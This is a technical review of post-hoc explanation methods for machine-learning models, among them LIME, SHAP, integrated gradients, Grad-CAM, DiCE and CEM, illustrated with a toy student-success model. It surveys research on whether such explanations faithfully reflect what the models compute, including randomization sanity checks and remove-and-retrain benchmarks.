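# Problems with post-hoc explanations of AI models: evidence from education and other fields

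## How post-hoc explanations of AI models are made

Suppose a school's software predicts that a student will probably fail a course. The teacher will want to know why. If the prediction comes from a short list of rules, the teacher can read them, but reading the thousands of numerical weights in a large neural network will not help, so the school has to find the reason some other way.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate procedure computes without changing the model. The model is normally a black box, meaning that people cannot follow its path from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An intrinsically interpretable model (also called interpretable by design), such as a small decision tree, needs no such procedure because people can understand its predictions by reading its parts directly. Lundberg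 and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a complex model, they propose a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Much of what follows depends on how well that approximation works.

Explanations can also be either local, covering a single prediction, such as one about a particular student, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Most of the methods below are local. Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Model-agnostic methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model that returns an output. Gradient-based methods use the internals of a neural network to measure how its output responds to small changes in its input.

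Sources disagree on whether gradient methods count as post-hoc. The doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) calls them "in-hoc" because they work with the model's weights at the moment of prediction. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists them as post-hoc. This report uses the wider definition of post-hoc for convenience, since gradient methods also explain an existing model and leave it unchanged.

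The methods are easier to compare using a very small invented model. It predicts a student's chance of passing from two yes/no inputs, called features: whether the student solved the quizzes and whether they watched the videos.

| Quizzes solved | Videos watched | Predicted chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

A student who watched the videos and did the quizzes has a predicted chance of 0.9. The quizzes add 0.4 for a student who watches no videos and 0.5 for a student who watches them, so even here there is no single obvious answer to how much of the 0.9 comes from the quizzes. Feature attribution methods, which give each feature a score for its contribution, are different ways of choosing an answer.

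### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model may be hopelessly complicated overall and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME first redescribes the case in parts that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image, each either present or absent. Then it goes through four steps:

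1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the case by switching off random parts.
2. Query: run the black box on every copy and record its answers.
3. Weight: give copies close to the original more weight than distant ones.
4. Fit: find the simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, that best reproduces those weighted answers.

The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

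$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ a candidate from the family $G$ of simple models, $\pi_x$ the measure of closeness to the case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty on complexity. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a weighted squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

with $z$ an altered copy and $z'$ its present-or-absent description. Ribeiro and colleagues let the weight fall off exponentially with squared distance, and they cap the number of features in the explanation at some $K$ that a reader can manage.

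In the invented model, suppose that LIME samples all four combinations equally often and halves a copy's weight for each feature switched off. The best linear fit then assigns about 0.47 to quizzes and about 0.27 to videos. It predicts 0.89 for the student who did both, while the real model returns 0.9. The gap is small in this case, and it arises because a linear model cannot reproduce the extra 0.1 that quizzes and videos add when combined.

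LIME can help a model's builders find flaws that accuracy scores don't reveal. In one of the original demonstrations, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME showed that the prediction rested on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

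The same paper describes two limits of the method. If the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of parts also restricts what an explanation can express. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the colour of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot convey.

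### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a prediction the features are the players. The procedure adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output moves at each step, and averages over every possible order. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to quizzes | Credit to videos |
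|---|---|---|
| quizzes first | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| videos first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages sum to 0.7, which is exactly 0.9 minus 0.2: the whole difference between a student who did both and a student who did neither. The extra 0.1 from the combination has gone half to each feature. In general, for a set $F$ of features, feature $i$ receives

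$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\Big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee brought these values together with several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP. They justify the values with a uniqueness theorem about methods that give each feature a score and add the scores up. Among these methods, only Shapley values meet three requirements: the scores sum to the actual output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). LIME with its usual settings does not meet all three, as the 0.89 above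 illustrates.

The first of two practical obstacles is that most models cannot run with a feature missing, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. In the example it meant "no". Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the features that are present. To make this feasible to calculate, they usually assume that features are independent and fill the gaps with values from the training data. If half of all students solve the quizzes and half, independently, watch the videos, filling the gaps this way lowers the scores from 0.45 and 0.25 to about 0.24 and 0.14, because the student is now compared with an average student at 0.525 instead of one who did nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, lists five choices that define an attribution, including the meaning of absence, the reference case and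 the neighbourhood that counts as local. It concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. The formula runs over every subset of features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. For a model with 420 inputs, a realistic size for a student model, the number of subsets has 127 digits.

KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic version, gets round this by sampling. It works like LIME, fitting a linear model to the black box's answers on altered copies, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit returns Shapley values. For a copy with $|z'|$ of the $M$ features present the weight is

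$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

This weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the fitted line through both of those outputs. In the small example, the line must pass through 0.2 and 0.9, and the two remaining combinations get equal weight. Quizzes alone add 0.4 and videos alone add 0.2, which leaves 0.1 of the 0.7 difference. Least squares splits this evenly, again giving 0.45 for quizzes and 0.25 for videos. The result is exact if the fit uses every subset of features, but an estimate if it uses only a sample of them.

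### Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one input changes. Neural networks learn by means of gradients with respect to their weights, and the same machinery gives gradients with respect to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to explain image classifiers. Close to a particular image $I_0$, they approximate the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ by a linear function,

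$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

and take the size of each entry of $w$ as the importance of the corresponding pixel. (For a colour image they keep the largest value across the colour channels.) Drawn as a heat map over the image, the result is a saliency map. It takes a single backward pass through the network, so it is very quick.

To have a gradient, the invented model must also be defined between the cases in the table. Let $q$ and $v$ be the shares of quizzes solved and videos watched, and let the output be $0.2 + 0.4q + 0.2v + 0.1qv$, which matches the table in all four cases. For the student who did everything, the gradient is 0.5 for quizzes and 0.3 for videos. These add up to 0.8, more than the 0.7 to be explained, because a gradient measures the rate of change at one point and its components need not add up to the total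 change.

The plain gradient method can miss a cause altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no importance, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

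Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to collect the gradients along the whole way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For images, the baseline is often a black picture. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For the quiz-and-video model, with a student who did nothing as the baseline, the scores are 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values.

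Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in that example, but they don't always. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, because it alone limits the output. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective", though they also offer a uniqueness theorem as a reason to choose integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provide four sets of axioms that do single out the method.

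Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, apply gradients deeper in the network. Their method is for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of filters. Each filter in the last such layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing where in the image it responds. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each feature map $A^k$ and averages it over the grid's $Z$ positions to get a single weight for that map:

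$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The heat map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps after ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only regions that support the class remain. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the map is a 14 by 14 grid. A map this coarse can show that the network responded to a cat and not to the dog beside it, but not which stripe or ear mattered.

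### Counterfactual methods: DiCE and CEM

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have decided differently, rather than a set of scores. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have received the loan with an income $10,000 higher. They argue that knowing this helps the applicant more than hearing about a "poor credit history", because changing the most important feature may not be enough to change the decision, and the applicant may not be able to change that feature at all.

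They build on an earlier formulation by Wachter and colleagues, which searches for an altered input $c$ that makes two quantities small at once: the distance between the model's output $f(c)$ and the desired outcome $y$, and the distance between $c$ and the original $x$. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), the method of Mothilal and colleagues, looks for $k$ such inputs together and rewards them for being unlike each other:

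$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much closeness and variety count. The first term stops affecting a candidate once it is safely past the decision threshold, because aiming for near-certainty would require larger changes than a person needs to make. The original version of DiCE uses gradients to find counterfactuals, so it requires a differentiable model.

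In the school example, a student who has done neither the quizzes nor the videos has a predicted 0.2 chance of passing. Suppose the software flags anyone below 0.5. The closest counterfactual is solving the quizzes, which raises the prediction to 0.6. Watching the videos alone raises it only to 0.4, so the student would still be flagged, even though the videos' Shapley value is 0.25. The only other counterfactual is doing both the quizzes and the videos.

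Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because each one is a direct output of it, whereas explanations from a simplified stand-in "lie" to some degree. They are right about the model's output, since the model does return 0.6 for the altered student. But the calculation does not show whether any student could make that change, or would pass after making it.

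CEM, the contrastive explanations method of Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrows a pair of terms from medicine. A patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, and the doctor diagnoses flu and not pneumonia. The symptoms present are the pertinent positives: a minimal set that is enough to justify the conclusion. The missing sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives, whose absence the conclusion depends on. To find pertinent negatives, CEM searches for the smallest addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that would change the predicted class:

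$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the prediction moves to another class, and the next two keep the addition small and confined to few features. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce realistic examples, to penalise additions that produce an unrealistic input. This term is optional, and Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out where they had too little data to train an autoencoder. To find a pertinent positive, the method searches for the smallest part of the input that yields the same class by itself. In one of their examples, a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would have changed the classification to a 5.

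Solved quizzes are the pertinent negative for the student with neither activity, because the prediction of failure depends on their absence. They are the pertinent positive for the student with both activities, because the model would still predict a pass from quizzes alone.

### Student models and the appeal of explaining afterwards

Some student models predict whether a student will pass or drop out (student success prediction). Others use a student's past answers to estimate what the student knows and predict the next answer (knowledge tracing). Still others detect boredom, confusion, or gaming the system, where a student gets through tutoring software by exploiting hints and guessing instead of learning.

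Models that are explained post hoc can have hundreds of inputs. *Evaluating the Explainers* (Swamy, Krco and colleagues, 2022), for example, examines a model that predicts whether students will pass a massive open online course (MOOC). The model converts the raw log of each student's clicks on videos and quizzes into 42 features for every week of the course, such as the average delay before watching a new lecture, the share of videos replayed and the time spent on problems. A ten-week course therefore has 420 inputs per student. A neural network reads the weeks as a sequence, in both directions, and outputs the probability that the student will pass. On one signal-processing course, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passing and on failing students) was 93.9%.

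Swamy and colleagues applied LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and CEM to this model. To compare the results, they had to convert them all, including the counterfactuals, to importance scores between 0 and 1. For CEM, they multiplied the size of each change by how much that feature varies among students. Because the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student, the researchers explained predictions for 100 students from each course rather than the thousands enrolled.

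People want different things from these explanations. Swamy writes in her thesis that teachers need to understand a model's recommendations before they can adapt their teaching to them, while students and parents need to feel confident that the predictions are fair and accurate. Researchers and developers use explanations to look for a model's mistakes. A list of 420 scores might suit a developer but would probably not help a parent much.

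Post-hoc methods became the default mainly because they don't require changes to the model. Swamy's thesis explains that they don't affect accuracy or add effort in training, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* likewise attributes their appeal to letting researchers keep a high-performing black box. Methods that did require changes could make the model less accurate. CAM, an older relative of Grad-CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final structure, so users had to rebuild and retrain the model. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised the classification error on a standard image benchmark from 30.38% to 33.40%, whereas Grad-CAM left it unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a model-agnostic method will also work on future classifiers. These are real advantages, but a method that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged can still give a wrong explanation of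 the model.

Pinto, Paquette and Bosch (2024), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks for Learner Modeling*, judged post-hoc methods inappropriate for use in education, writing that studies in both educational and non-educational settings "have highlighted fundamental problems with these approaches". They name three. Different techniques disagree with one another, as Swamy and colleagues had found on MOOCs. Counterfactual methods risk producing unjustified counterfactuals, which are altered cases that the model's training data do not support. Treating a model as a literal black box also requires "blind" assumptions about it, a point they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

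Their paper is a four-page project proposal that reports no new test of post-hoc methods, so its conclusion is only as strong as the studies it cites. The three problems also don't affect every method equally. Pinto (2024), in the slides *Towards a future with robust explainable AI in education*, links the blind assumptions to methods that don't use the model's internals. That describes LIME and KernelSHAP well, but not integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which compute their scores from the network's own gradients. Criticism of those two methods has to rest on other grounds.

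## Faithfulness: whether an explanation shows what the model does

Suppose the school's software flags a student as likely to fail, giving most weight to the student's enrolment date, but the explanation cites the student's few solved quizzes and long delays before watching lectures. The teacher finds this convincing because failing students often do behave that way. The teacher may then spend weeks getting the student to solve quizzes, and the prediction will hardly change.

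That explanation is plausible but not faithful. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it seems right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two, and they cite Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper as one example. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

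In education, Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, because people won't use an explanation they can't understand and may be misled by an unfaithful one. They treat plausibility as a precondition of intelligibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is more critical of plausibility, calling its pursuit in AI explanations an ethical issue. The difference matters most when the model is bad. A faithful explanation of the enrolment-date model should look wrong to a teacher, which is a useful warning. Teachers may not get that warning if the developers chose their explanation method because teachers liked its output.

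### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

If people understood a model well enough to say whether an explanation of it was right, they wouldn't need the explanation. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also reject the indirect test of whether people make better decisions with the explanations. Their counterexample is a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

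In medical imaging, researchers can check whether a saliency map falls inside the area that a radiologist has marked as abnormal. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2020) takes up this problem. Agreement with the marks measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the marks show which part of the image the model should use, and the model may be using another part. If a network detected pneumonia from a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map would highlight the stamp and score very badly, while a map that always highlighted the lungs would score well. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault. The comparison is still useful for doctors who want help finding the abnormality, because they need the map to highlight the right place, regardless of why it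 does.

Pinto and Paquette recommend two tests in which people use the explanation instead of giving their opinion of it. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they work out which change to the input would alter that output. Both tests come much closer to measuring faithfulness than opinions do, because people's answers are checked against what the model actually does. But a teacher might predict the output correctly from knowing the students, without help from the explanation, so these tests need a comparison group that gets no explanations.

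Most researchers test faithfulness by changing something and measuring the effect on either the explanation or the model's accuracy. These tests don't observe the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will therefore be wrong for some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input.

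### Randomizing the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both tests compare the maps that one method produces for the same image from two networks with the same architecture.

The first, the model parameter randomization test, compares a network that has its trained weights with one that has random weights. In the main version, the researchers randomize the top layer (nearest the output), then each layer below it in turn, until no trained weights remain. In another version, they randomize only a single layer.

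The second is the data randomization test. The researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it correctly predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can do this only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

If a saliency map stays the same when the model's weights are randomized, it cannot explain the trained model, because everything the model learned is in its weights. The map may still reflect the image or the architecture, which shapes a network's responses even before training, but it does not show why the trained network gave a particular answer. In an example from Adebayo and colleagues, diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it did not explain the relationship between the scan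 and the diagnosis.

They ran the tests on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It was popular because its maps are much cleaner, but they barely changed as the network's learned weights were replaced with random values.

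Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they took the sign of each score into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline remains visible because the method multiplies the collected gradients by the difference between each pixel and its baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero in any network, trained or not, so a white digit on a black background always shows up as a digit. The method does respond to the weights, but a person looking at the map may not notice. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from the network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

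They also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no model. The two looked strikingly alike. Since a bird's edges are on the bird, an edge detector will often seem to highlight the part of the image the classifier used.

Some methods are much more likely to fail these tests than others. LIME and KernelSHAP, the usual choices for student models, compute their scores from the model's outputs, so the scores will normally change when randomizing the weights changes those outputs. These methods may still be unfaithful for other reasons.

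### Why some maps redraw the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what Guided Backpropagation does in a small convolutional network with random weights. Each filter $w$ is applied to an image patch $y$ and responds only if $w^T y > 0$, meaning the filter resembles the patch at least a little. Each filter also has a second weight $V$ that connects its response to the output. The plain gradient adds up the filters that responded, each multiplied by its $V$. Because random values of $V$ are as often negative as positive, the filters cancel out and the resulting map is noise.

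Guided Backpropagation replaces each negative $V$ with zero, so nothing cancels. When $V$ and the entries of $w$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V,0)\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^T y>0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which points in the direction of the patch itself. The filters that responded all lean towards the patch, and their average reproduces it. Put the patches together and the result is approximately the original image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The theorem needs a large number of filters, but the small filters of convolutional networks keep that number manageable. DeconvNet, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, behaves similarly in networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest response in each neighbourhood.

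After training, the filters do not respond to some kinds of patch, such as those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. Without the dull background, the map looks even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested the theory by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same despite the new classification.

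Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different fault in a wider group of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, starts with a relevance score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, down to the pixels. Some versions pass on positive contributions only, which amounts to multiplying the relevance by one matrix per layer, none with a negative entry. Under fairly mild conditions, the product $C$ of a long chain of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^T$. For any starting relevance $v$,

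$$Cv = (\gamma^T v)\,c$$

so the map always has the pattern $c$, and the starting point affects only its overall scale. Normalizing the map for display removes even that.

An invented example shows how quickly explanations for different classes can become alike. Each layer has two units, and relevance starts on the first unit for "cat" and on the second for "dog". The first unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first unit in the next layer and 0.4 to the second, and the second unit does the reverse. For "cat", the relevance is split (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. For "dog", the split after three layers is (0.496, 0.504), so the two explanations are nearly identical.

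Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They generated maps for the correct class and for a random other class, then compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, was the only modified method that did well. When the researchers removed that mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. The fault doesn't affect integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP.

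Their paper also reports a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. The original finding that the maps did not change at all was therefore too strong. But randomizing only the last layer, which determines the class the model predicts, still left the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged.

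*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable interpretation of these methods. It proposes that their maps represent the input information used in the decision and should not be read as scores for the inputs. It also notes that such methods have helped people detect spurious correlations. A map might show which parts of an image get through the network's filters without showing which of them favoured "cat" over "dog". That would be of some use to a developer, but it is much less than most people expect from a heat map labelled with a class name.

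### What the randomization tests confound

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tests' results depend on the task as well as the method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network may well do so too. Both maps then correctly highlight the digit, so their similarity is weak evidence about the method. Photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, often have a single centred object and may cause the same problem.

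They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not favour. In one, the network classified digits by whether the bottom half was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps from Guided Backpropagation now differed from those of a random network and highlighted the relevant object. The plain gradient did equally well.

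This is a real correction because it shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on training. It doesn't refute the theory of Nie and colleagues, who had already found that trained convolutional filters determine which patches survive. A network trained to ignore baboons may have filters that don't respond to them. The evidence is also fairly limited. Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps, and the network for paired photographs reached an accuracy of only about 0.77, so it may not always have relied on the right half.

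Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly under randomization. But they were substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding the image patches that mattered to the prediction, which the researchers tested by replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies.

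One reason lies in how the tests measure similarity. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = \ell(A,B)\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+k}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+k}$$

where $\ell$ compares the average values of the two patches, cov is their covariance, var a variance and $k$ a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that draws random dots will therefore pass the test with top marks. Gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to that.

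The other reason is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on that grass, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the signals in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of signals. Random weights then give the weaker group the larger positive contribution with a probability of at most about 3%. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the outputs before and after a layer was randomized were clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would be wrong.

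Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, but they conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects the map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. This seems the right way to read the 2018 results. A map that doesn't depend on the last layer has a serious problem, but a large change alone isn't a reason to trust a map.

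Some recent papers misinterpret or misreport sanity checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a new image classifier by randomizing its layers, finds low similarity between the maps, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noise would also have produced low similarity. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) errs in the other direction. It says sanity checks show that Grad-CAM's maps are only weakly tied to what the network learned, although Grad-CAM passed the original tests.

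### Removing features and retraining

Another way to test a feature attribution is to remove the pixels it ranks as most important and measure the model's accuracy again. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall sharply. But an image with thousands of pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall sharply because of the grey pixels themselves, regardless of what information they replaced.

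Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect is. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on pictures damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed, but the first network couldn't use it.

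Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. See how far test accuracy falls. A better ranking causes a bigger drop.

Researchers first tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve useless features were gone.

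The main experiment compared 18 attribution methods and variants with two controls that don't use the model, a random ranking and an edge detector, on three collections of photographs. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, at every level of removal and on every collection. They also did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Two similar methods did far better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

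The benchmark measures something slightly different from faithfulness, so a method that loses to random guessing on it isn't necessarily unfaithful. The retrained network is a new model that can learn from whatever features remain. Suppose a model relies entirely on the number of quizzes a student solved, and the points earned on quizzes carry the same information. An explanation that names only the number solved is perfectly faithful, but a model retrained without that feature will use the points instead and lose no accuracy. A model with 42 activity features for every week of a course probably has many such overlaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once the last overlapping feature is removed. A drop is fairly good evidence that the method found something informative, but the absence of one is much harder to interpret.

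In images, neighbouring pixels overlap in this way. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a new network can presumably fill in from those next to them. A method might then do well just because its maps are smooth. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment consistent with this. With integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks), accuracy on small photographs didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and blurry, was among the best methods. The researchers' own method was slightly behind, but caught up when they smoothed its maps.

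*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, finds that the benchmark has a persistent bias linked to blurriness and advises caution in using it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a method always removes a bird-shaped area, the network can use that shape to identify the bird.

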